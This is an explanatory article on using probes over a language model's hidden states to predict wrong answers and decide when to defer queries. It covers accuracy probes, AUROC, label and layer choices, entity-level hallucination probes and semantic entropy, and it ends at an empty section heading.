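# Probes on a language model's hidden states as signals for deferral

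## Deferral and the three places its signal can come from

Deferral means passing a query or task to a person or a stronger model instead of delivering the answer of the language model that first received it (the acting model). When deciding whether to defer, a system needs a signal that separates answers worth delivering from answers likely to be wrong. One line of research looks for this signal in the numbers the acting model computes as it reads a query and writes its answer. Researchers read the signal with a probe, a small classifier they train separately from the model.

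*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. A person who knew Kalai could have given the right date, and perhaps a model with a search engine could have too, so DeepSeek-V3 should have deferred the question. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guesses partly to the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score.

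A deferred query may go to a larger model or to a person. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which a small model handles the easy queries and a rule sends the hard ones to a larger, more expensive model. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations, such as hospitals, that keep their data on their own machines and may have no larger model to use, so the last resort is a person. Both settings need a signal for when to defer, and that signal can come from three places.

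### Self-report, output and hidden states

A self-report is the acting model's own judgement of its answer. The model may state it in words, or a researcher may read it from the probability the model gives to "Yes" or "True" when asked whether the answer is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave the probability version its usual name, P(True). They showed a model a question and an answer it had produced, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". The method requires no training, but it relies on the model to find its own mistakes. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was mostly close to 50% and poorly calibrated; adding examples improved it. The words "if you know" in the birthday query were a crude request for a self-report, but the model still guessed.

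The output offers a different kind of evidence. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. An output-only rejector is a deferral rule that sees only what leaves the model: the text, the token probabilities, or the agreement among several sampled answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, illustrate agreement with the capital of France. A model that has the fact returns Paris each time, while one that lacks it may return Naples, Rome and Berlin. Three different birthdays for one man would have set off the same alarm. The drawback is cost, since such methods typically sample between five and ten answers per query. (Semantic entropy, a refinement, groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.)

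Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, but they reflect wording as well as truth. Multiplying them over a whole answer penalises long answers, as Gupta and colleagues point out, and averaging them can overcorrect, so that the system defers short answers too readily. Common phrases also score well whether or not they are true. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports that OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" nearly 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates".

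The remaining place is inside the model. Azaria and Mitchell give a reason to expect a useful signal there. A model writes one token at a time and cannot take a token back. In their example, a model writes that Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, is in "the republic of". Morocco is a kingdom, so the correct country no longer fits, and the model continues with "Niger". The sentence is false, but the model's hidden states after the last word may still differ from those after a true sentence. A probe is one way to test whether they do.

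### What a linear probe computes

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer recomputes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's hidden state to compute probabilities for the next token. One of the models examined in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is small but has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

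A probe typically takes one of these vectors. A token's vector draws only on the text up to that point, so the choice of token determines what the probe can detect. The pre-generation state is taken at the last token of the prompt and can reflect only the query. An answer state is taken at the end of the generated answer and can reflect the answer too.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a function called the sigmoid:

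p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state, w₁ to w_d are the weights and b is the constant. Goel and colleagues first rescale each number by its mean and standard deviation in the training data, a common step that keeps entries with large values from dominating. Suppose a hidden state had only three entries, 1.0, −0.5 and 2.0, with weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.4. The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 1.2, and the sigmoid turns 1.2 into 0.77. If the training labels record whether each answer was correct, the classifier is an accuracy probe, and 0.77 is its estimate of the probability that this answer is correct. Training adjusts the probe's weights and constant (4,097 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B) and leaves the acting model's weights fixed.

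Goel and colleagues prefer the linear form to more elaborate classifiers because a flexible classifier might reach high accuracy by building complicated boundaries of its own, whereas a weighted sum succeeds only if the information already lies along a direction in the hidden state. The linear form also takes very little computation. Alkiek and colleagues report that a probe needs one dot product, which is the weighted sum above, and adds no measurable delay.

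### A design between the other two

| Signal | What it reads | Training labels | Added cost per query | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model's verdict on its own answer | Not required | One further short prompt | No |
| Output: token probabilities | Probabilities of the tokens written | Not required | Almost none | No, but the provider must release the probabilities |
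| Output: agreement | Several sampled answers | Not required | Typically 5 to 10 generations | No |
| Accuracy probe | Usually one hidden state | Answers marked right or wrong | One weighted sum | Yes |

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of classifiers that may decline to answer, describes a "separated rejector", a filter that operates independently of the predictor it guards. Developers can add such a filter to an existing predictor without rebuilding it, but a rejector that shares no information with the predictor often rejects poorly, because it cannot always exploit the pattern of the predictor's mistakes. A probe is only partly separate. It is trained separately, with labels from outside the acting model, so the labels don't depend on the model's assessment of itself. But its input is the model's hidden states on the query, which avoids part of the separated rejector's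 weakness.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that probing requires access to a model's internal representations, which restricts outside researchers to open models. A company can probe a model it runs itself, but a customer who receives only text from someone else's model cannot.

A successful probe doesn't necessarily show that a model has private knowledge of its own errors, because much of what the probe detects may be the difficulty of the question. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict one model's correctness from a different model's hidden states. These probes matched probes on the model's own states for two of three models on factual questions, and for all three in mathematics. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so another model's states can be nearly as informative. When the comparison was limited to questions on which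 the models differed in correctness, probes on a model's own states had a modest advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics. A probe can be useful for deferral whether it detects private knowledge or question difficulty.

### Origins in 2022 and 2023

Training simple classifiers on the hidden states of a fixed network was an established practice before anyone applied it to a language model's mistakes, and *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) places two early studies in that tradition. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They added an extra output for this prediction, called P(IK) for "I know", and trained it to match the share of correct answers among 30 samples per question. This training also updated the whole model, so P(IK)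 is a forerunner of the probe but not strictly a probe itself. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a model's hidden states without changing the model. They fed the model true and false statements on six topics, trained the classifier on five, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of those statements came from tables of facts. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote, a test closer to deferral, accuracy was only about 64%, rising to 71% after the researchers used some of the sentences to reset the cut-off.

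### How researchers measure a signal

Accuracy depends on the cut-off, so most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, five are in the right order, and the exception is the correct answer at 0.4 paired with the wrong one at 0.6. The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

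AUROC allows a direct comparison of all three kinds of signal. For trivia answers from Mistral-7b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues measured 0.74 for P(True), 0.75 for the lowest token probability and 0.85 for a probe, each in a version that focused on the exact answer within the longer response. Only the probe had the advantage of training on the same kind of question.

Pooled AUROC compares correct and wrong answers across all questions in a test, whereas within-question AUROC compares only correct and wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are correct, and all ten score 1. One answer to the hard question is correct, and all ten score 0. Pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within-question AUROC is 0.5 because all answers to the same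 question have the same score. The scores can be used to tell the easy question from the hard one, but not to pick out a correct answer to either.

The arithmetic behind this is general. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

pooled = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between

The weight λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example above, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so λ is 0.18. The between-question AUROC is about 0.99, and the weighted average is 0.9. Many tests collect only one answer per question, so λ is zero and the result doesn't measure ranking within a question. Even with repeated attempts, the between-question part can dominate the average. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that was given each task's difficulty but nothing about the attempt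 in progress scored 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

Recognising hard questions is valuable for deferral because passing them on removes errors. It does not help a system choose among several answers to the same query, and a classifier that does not use the acting model's hidden states might recognise hard questions just as well.

AUROC measures how well the scores rank answers, but a working system also needs a cut-off to decide which answers to deliver and which to defer. Coverage is the share of queries the system answers. With the five scores above and a cut-off of 0.5, the system delivers three answers, one of them wrong, for 60% coverage. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 leaves two answers, both correct, for 40% coverage. At either cut-off, the system defers the correct answer scored 0.4 to the person or stronger model. The best cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong answer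 is than a deferral.

A probe is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave the 0.83 unchanged. Kadavath and colleagues measure calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and averaging the gap between predicted and actual frequency across the bins.

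All of these figures hold for the data they were measured on, but they may not hold under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) create this shift by training on one set of programming tasks and testing on another, or by keeping the pool of problems and changing the programming language. The effect can differ by task. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages from stories, where the scores were also uniformly too low. Adding LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming questions to the training data raised the LAMBADA figure to 0.853.

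## How a probe is trained and when it reads the model

Fitting a probe takes little time, and most of the effort goes into its training data. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted theirs in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, after using about 160 hours of GPU time, mostly to run six language models over more than 100,000 questions. Most studies collect questions, have the acting model answer them, grade the answers, store a hidden state for each one, and fit a classifier that predicts the grade from the hidden state.

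### Questions, answers and grades

The acting model must get a fair number of the questions right and a fair number wrong, because a probe learns from the contrast. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore picked question sets of medium difficulty for their models. They also avoided multiple-choice formats, in which a lucky guess would enter the training data as a correct answer. Researchers often have the model answer greedily, always writing the most probable next token, so that it gives the same answer every time. Orgad and colleagues dropped refusals, since a system can easily spot them without a probe, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

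Simple text matching can grade short answers, but it marks a correct answer wrong when the model uses another name for the right thing. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, used a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, to grade the answers of Qwen3.5-9B. They ran the grader with three sets of instructions and kept only answers on which all three verdicts agreed, which removed 2.3% of the data. Blind human grading of 100 of the remaining answers agreed with the grader's verdict on 98. The filter makes the test slightly easier than real use, where a probe also has to score borderline answers.

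Researchers then divide the data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing settings such as the layer, and a test set for the final measurement. All answers to one question belong in the same set. If a model answers each question ten times, all ten answers share one pre-generation state. Splitting them at random would therefore test the probe on vectors whose grades it was trained on, and the AUROC would partly measure memorisation. Liu and colleagues assign questions to sets by identifier, so a question stays in the same set whether the model answers it from memory or with a reference passage.

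### The loss and the choice of layer

Training looks for weights that make the probe's probabilities fit the grades. Let yᵢ be 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let pᵢ be the probe's estimate that it is correct. Regularised logistic regression minimises this loss over N answers:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + α (w₁² + … + w_d²)

The first part, cross-entropy, is largest for confident mistakes. An answer that the probe scores at 0.77 adds 0.26 to the sum if it is correct and 1.47 if it is wrong. A wrong answer scored at 0.99 adds 4.6. The second part penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

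The penalty matters because a hidden state may have more entries than there are training examples. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) had only 458 training problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and hidden states with thousands of entries. With that many weights, a linear classifier can usually separate 458 examples perfectly even if their labels are random, and it will then do badly on new ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried eight values of α between 0.001 and 10,000 and kept the one that did best on validation data. They used the same data to calibrate the scores with Platt scaling, which fits another logistic curve to map scores to observed frequencies.

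Researchers also use validation data to choose the layer. They fit one probe per layer and measure only the best one on the test set. Choosing by test results would inflate the score, since the best of 32 noisy scores is partly luck. The best layer tends to be in the middle or later part of the network. On trivia questions, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found it at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 44 of 64 in DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. It also depends on the task. For the 70B model, AUROC on simple sums was 0.835 at layer 76 but 0.979 at layer 32, so a layer chosen on trivia can miss much of the signal on other tasks.

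Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the difference between two averages as the probe's weights, instead of fitting the weights by logistic regression. One was the average hidden state for questions the model got right, and the other was the average for questions it got wrong. A new hidden state's score is its position along the direction given by these weights. The scores rank questions but are not probabilities. The method needs little data. Training on 160 graded answers gave stable results on trivia, and 2,560 did as well as 48,540.

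### What each choice of label means

A model that samples its answers may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so "correct" can be defined in several ways. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared four of these definitions.

| Label | What the probe learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Whether the one answer written without randomness is right |
| Majority vote | Whether the most common of K sampled answers is right |
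| Pass@K | Whether at least one of K sampled answers is right |
| Success rate | The share of K sampled answers that are right |

If a model gets a question right on 40% of attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts is right is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, while the chance that at least three are right is 32%. A probe trained on pass@5 would rate this question as safe, although a system that delivers a single answer would usually be wrong. Such a system needs a probe trained to predict whether one answer will be right. Pass@K makes sense where something else can pick out the good attempt, as tests can for a computer program, and Lugoloobi and colleagues used it for their programming tasks.

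The success rate carries more information than a single grade but takes more compute to collect. Lugoloobi and colleagues drew 50 samples per question from the smaller models and 5 from the larger GPT-OSS-20B. If the true rate is 0.5, an estimate from 5 samples has a standard error of 0.22, compared with 0.07 for 50 samples. Because the label is now a fraction, they replaced logistic regression with a linear regression that minimises squared error and kept the same penalty on the weights.

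Greedy and majority labels can produce similar rankings. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a probe on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached an AUROC of 0.837 with greedy labels and 0.838 with majority labels from five answers. All four labels require an answer key. Semantic entropy probes don't need one because their labels are based on how much sampled answers disagree.

### Which token to read

Orgad and colleagues tested how much the position of the hidden state matters. They let models answer freely, often in full sentences, and singled out the exact answer tokens, meaning those that would change the answer from right to wrong if someone altered them. In a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, the exact answer is "Hartford". They trained a separate probe for each position and measured these AUROCs on trivia (TriviaQA), on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun (Winobias) and on mathematics:

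| Position | Mistral-7b-instruct: trivia | Pronouns | Maths | Llama 3 8B-instruct: trivia | Pronouns | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token was best in every column, with a margin of 0.02 to 0.18 over the last token. For Mistral on trivia, the probe did worse at the end of the response, when the model had written its whole answer, than at the end of the prompt. Across a response, AUROC typically started high just after the prompt, fell during the opening words, peaked at the exact answer and rose again, less strongly, towards the end.

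Orgad and colleagues had a language model extract the exact answer from each response, which takes far more computation than running the probe. Probing the token just after the exact answer worked about as well as probing the answer itself, so if a model replies with only the answer, a system can probably read the end of the reply and skip the extraction.

The position also determines when a system can defer. A pre-generation probe can send a query elsewhere before the acting model generates any text, whereas a probe on an answer state can do so only after the system has used the compute to generate an answer. Alkiek and colleagues examine this trade-off in HARISSA. Small shifts in position matter too. Lugoloobi and colleagues looked for the best position among the last few tokens of the prompt, which close the user's message and open the model's turn, and found that it differed from model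 to model.

### Which internal signals carry the most information

A model computes more than hidden states on its way to an answer. Liu and colleagues recorded four kinds of signal from Qwen3.5-9B as it answered questions:

- the hidden states at layer 17
- five statistics of the token probabilities
- the size and effect of what each layer adds to the hidden state
- the pattern of attention, the mechanism through which a token's vector draws on earlier tokens

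They trained a small neural network on each of the 15 possible combinations and then searched for the best set of networks to combine. The training questions required several facts put together. For testing they used new questions of that kind and three sets of simpler questions that they had kept out of training. When the model answered from memory, the AUROCs were:

| Signals | Multi-fact questions | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
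|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| Everything except hidden states | 0.832 | 0.900 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
| Best combination found | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |

Hidden states were the strongest single signal, and adding the other three helped only a little. Liu and colleagues compared a detector that used hidden states alone with one that used all four signals, on the same examples, including answers written with a reference passage. The added signals improved the score by between 0.005 and 0.021, with the largest gains on some of the simpler question sets, which were not used in training. Surprisingly, the three weaker signals together nearly matched hidden states on the multi-fact questions, so hidden states seem to add little there beyond what the rest of the model's computation reveals. Hidden states did better than the other three signals on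 the question sets that were not used in training.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in the answer tokens. They retrained the detector with the features of either the question or the answer blanked out. Without the answer's features, AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.874 to 0.842, the largest loss in the experiment, while removing the question's features had almost no effect. But on the multi-fact questions, a detector without the answer's features still reached 0.831, against 0.839 for the full version. The question's features included some record of the attention they received from the answer, so this detector still had some information about it. Even so, the small drop suggests that much of the information is available before the model starts to write. Orgad and colleagues may have found larger differences because they used longer responses, in which the answer is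 easier to miss, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for the answer alone and used every token of it.

### Predicting success on factual questions before the answer

A pre-generation probe takes the least compute to use, since the acting model only has to process the prompt. It forecasts whether the model is likely to succeed, but cannot rank answers to the same question.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested how well such a forecast generalizes. They trained their probe only on TriviaQA and applied it to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions, 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, and 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth years of notable people. Its AUROCs were lowest on questions about Olympic gold medals, at 0.59 to 0.77.

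The wording of a question alone also gives a good forecast if the questions resemble those in training. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on a numerical summary of each question's text from a separate OpenAI model, with no access to the acting model's hidden states. On trivia, the better of two classifiers beat the probe for all six models, scoring 0.83 to 0.90. On cities, which neither classifier had trained on, the best text-based scores were 0.66 to 0.71, and the probe did better for every model. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a text classifier fine-tuned on questions and answers. It came within 0.01 of their detector on the multi-fact questions but trailed by 0.11 on TriviaQA. A developer whose queries stay close to the training data may therefore not need hidden states.

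The trivia probe predicted success on single sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, but its AUROCs were only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness along different directions, but the good results on sums complicate that explanation. The GSM8K prompt also asked for a bare number with no working, so the test combined several reasoning steps with an unusual way of answering, and the models got only 11% to 44% of the problems right. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did noticeably better, so the trivia probe's failure doesn't mean that success on GSM8K is unpredictable.

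Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt told them to give an answer, and these questions had the lowest probe scores. Confident answers that were nearly right had high scores. For example, Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and the question had one of the highest scores among those it answered wrongly. Milne is a famous author, so a forecast based on the question alone would reasonably be high.

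### Predicting success on mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes directly on mathematics and programming questions. They used several Qwen2.5 models, a Qwen model that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. For comparison, they trained one classifier on question length and another on the question's words.

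On MATH, probes for the Qwen2.5-Math models and GPT-OSS-20B predicted whether the majority vote was correct with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.86. The word-based classifier reached 0.76 to 0.78, so the hidden states added useful information. The results on programming were less clear. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe scored 0.91 and the word-based classifier 0.86, but for the DeepSeek-trained model, the word-based classifier did slightly better, at 0.83 against 0.81.

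The researchers also tested whether the probes simply detect what people find hard. They used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary schools, with difficulty ratings based on students' results. A probe trained on these ratings ranked the problems with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order. A probe trained on the model's own success rate reached 0.40 to 0.64. Some of that gap may come from noise in the success rates, which for GPT-OSS-20B were based on five samples. But the probe trained on success rates predicted which problems GPT-OSS-20B would fail better than the students' ratings did at every level of effort, so the signal it detects is partly specific to the model.

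### The effect of longer reasoning

According to Lugoloobi and colleagues' main result, the forecast gets worse as the model reasons for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high effort, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A non-linear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, recovered much of the loss and averaged 0.76 at high effort. The AUROCs are averages over three test sets, but the accuracies come from MATH alone, and the separate results tell a different story:

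| Test set | Questions | Accuracy, low → high effort | Linear probe, low → high effort | Non-linear probe, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% → 92.0% | 0.848 → 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% → 94.4% | 0.767 → 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% → 93.3% | 0.731 → 0.375 | 0.858 |

The probe did not get worse on MATH, where the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, a competition paper with 30 questions. GPT-OSS-20B got 28 of them right at high effort, so the AUROC there depends on how the probe scored two wrong answers. The non-linear probe's recovery comes entirely from the same two answers, and it did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

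There is better evidence that reasoning makes forecasts harder on some material. On the 2,975 AMC problems in the test set, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691 as the model's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 83.7%. On MATH, the probe scored 0.838 for the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.739 for the version trained to reason. A plausible cause is that a reasoning model generates thousands of tokens between the probe's reading and the answer, and may make or correct mistakes along the way. Reading again later might help, as in studies that probe an agent at each round of a task, but Lugoloobi and colleagues did not probe during generation.

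### Choosing a model with pre-generation probes

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of five options should answer each question: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the DeepSeek-trained Qwen model, or GPT-OSS-20B at one of its three levels of effort. Each option has its own probe, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

p̂ − λĉ

where p̂ is the probe's estimate of success, ĉ is the option's average cost rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has p̂ = 0.80 and ĉ = 0.1, and an expensive one has p̂ = 0.95 and ĉ = 1. With λ = 0.1 the values are 0.79 and 0.85, and the expensive model answers. With λ = 0.2 they are 0.78 and 0.75, and the question goes to the cheap one.

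On MATH, this system got 92.1% of the questions right for $12.56. GPT-OSS-20B at high effort got 92.0% for $40.00, and the paper's headline saving of up to 70% comes from this comparison. Running the same model at medium effort would be a better alternative for a developer, since it got 91.4% for $11.78. Compared with that, the probes added 0.7 of a percentage point for slightly more money. They looked more useful when the system ignored cost and chose the option most likely to succeed. It then reached 93.1% for $26.18, which was more accurate than any single option and still cheaper than high effort. With perfect forecasts it could have reached 95.7% for $6.44, so better probes could improve the results considerably. On GSM8K there was nothing to gain, because the cheap Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already as accurate as the most expensive option.

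A simpler version is closer to how most systems defer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers a question if its probe predicts at least a 60% chance of success; otherwise, the question goes to GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. This matched the stronger model's accuracy on MATH at 17% lower cost.

### Long answers

A single score is a poor fit for an answer of several paragraphs, which can mix true and false statements. Splitting the text into claims and checking each against outside sources requires waiting for complete sentences and running many searches. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead score entities, such as names, dates and citations, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. An entity has a clear first and last token, so a probe can score it as the model writes it.

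Labelling the data is the most demanding part of training a probe. Obeso and colleagues wrote prompts on topics such as biology, famous people and court cases, and had the acting model give long, detailed replies. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each reply, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity as supported or not. The researchers counted an entity as fabricated if Claude found too little evidence for it. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with planted errors, the procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Label errors at these rates limit both what a probe can learn and how precisely researchers can measure its performance.

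The probe has the usual linear form, but it runs on every token and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a fabricated entity. Often only part of an entity is wrong. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the mistake may lie entirely in the final "02". The loss therefore has two parts:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_tokens wᵢ CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ_entities CE(y_s, max pᵢ)

CE is the cross-entropy from before, and y is now 1 for fabricated entities. The first sum compares every token's score with its label, and the weights wᵢ count tokens inside entities ten times as heavily as the others. The second sum uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag a fabrication, while every token in a genuine entity must score low. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the emphasis shifts from the first sum to the second.

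On long replies from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe separated fabricated from supported entities with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. On medical questions that Obeso and colleagues had kept out of training, the probe reached 0.87 and semantic entropy 0.60. A probe trained on long replies also worked reasonably well on short trivia answers, coming within 0.05 of a probe trained on trivia. A probe trained on short answers fell about 0.10 behind when tested on long replies, so labels from short questions, which are easier to collect, can't fully replace labels from long replies.

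A stronger version adds small trainable matrices to the acting model's layers, a method called LoRA, and raises AUROC to 0.90. This is not strictly a probe, because the added matrices change the acting model and can change what it writes. Obeso and colleagues limited these side effects by penalizing differences between the original and altered models' token probabilities. LoRA versions trained on one model also worked on text written by other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Much of what they detect can therefore be detected without the hidden states of the model that wrote the text.

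*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, on the argument that a weighted sum misses non-linear patterns, and reports a significant improvement in detection. Lugoloobi and colleagues' results on MATH and GSM8K are a reason not to expect that gain everywhere.

An AUROC of 0.87 still leaves many errors. Suppose a reply contains 40 genuine entities and 10 fabricated ones, and the cut-off is set so that the probe wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones. The linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B would then flag four genuine entities and about six fabricated ones, and miss about four fabricated ones. It may also miss false statements that contain no fabricated entity, such as a real scientist credited with someone else's real discovery.

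Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping a reply as soon as any token's score crossed a cut-off and replacing it with "I don't know". They used the LoRA version on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter cut-offs made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing fabrications meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider that loss too large for practical use when the system can only abstain. A system that can defer would send the blocked questions to a person or a stronger model, so the trade-off would depend on the cost of consulting them.

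## Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues train their semantic entropy probe (SEP) on how much a model's sampled answers disagree, instead of on graded answers. The probe uses the model's hidden state on a question to predict whether the model would give many different answers if asked ten times. A system can then defer questions with high predicted disagreement.

### From sampled answers to semantic entropy

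Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the underlying measure to find what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When a user asks for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model may reply KRAS G12C, which is right, on one attempt and KRAS G12D on the next. Nothing in the question has changed, so the variation suggests a guess. But varied wording alone does not, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The measure therefore groups answers by meaning before it counts them:

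1. Sample N answers from the model, usually ten, with enough randomness for less likely answers to appear.
2. Take the answers one at a time. Add each to an existing cluster if it means the same as an answer already there, and otherwise start a new cluster. Two answers mean the same if each entails the other, which a separate language model judges.
3. Divide the number of answers in each cluster by N. This gives the cluster's share, p_k.
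4. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Entailment has to hold in both directions. If a broadcaster launched a service on 1 October 1998, it launched it in 1998, but the reverse does not follow. The test therefore separates vague answers from specific ones, which is sometimes unhelpful. Farquhar and colleagues give this example as a case where the entropy was too high, because the model wasn't really in doubt about the date.

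Suppose ten answers are clustered by meaning into groups of six, three and one. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). The entropy is 0 if all ten answers share one meaning and 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, if each has a different meaning.

The SEP paper's formula for the shares contains a misprint. Kossen and colleagues describe a share as the fraction of answers in a cluster, but their formula divides by the number of clusters instead of the number of samples. In the example, that would give shares of 2, 1 and 0.33 and an entropy of −1.02, which is impossible because entropy can't be negative. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) print the correct formula in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*.

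This is the discrete form of semantic entropy, which needs only the text of the answers. Another form weights clusters by the model's token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. P(True) averaged 0.70, and an accuracy probe, a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state, averaged 0.69. SEPs are meant to keep that advantage without generating ten extra answers to every query.

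### Training on entropy instead of correctness

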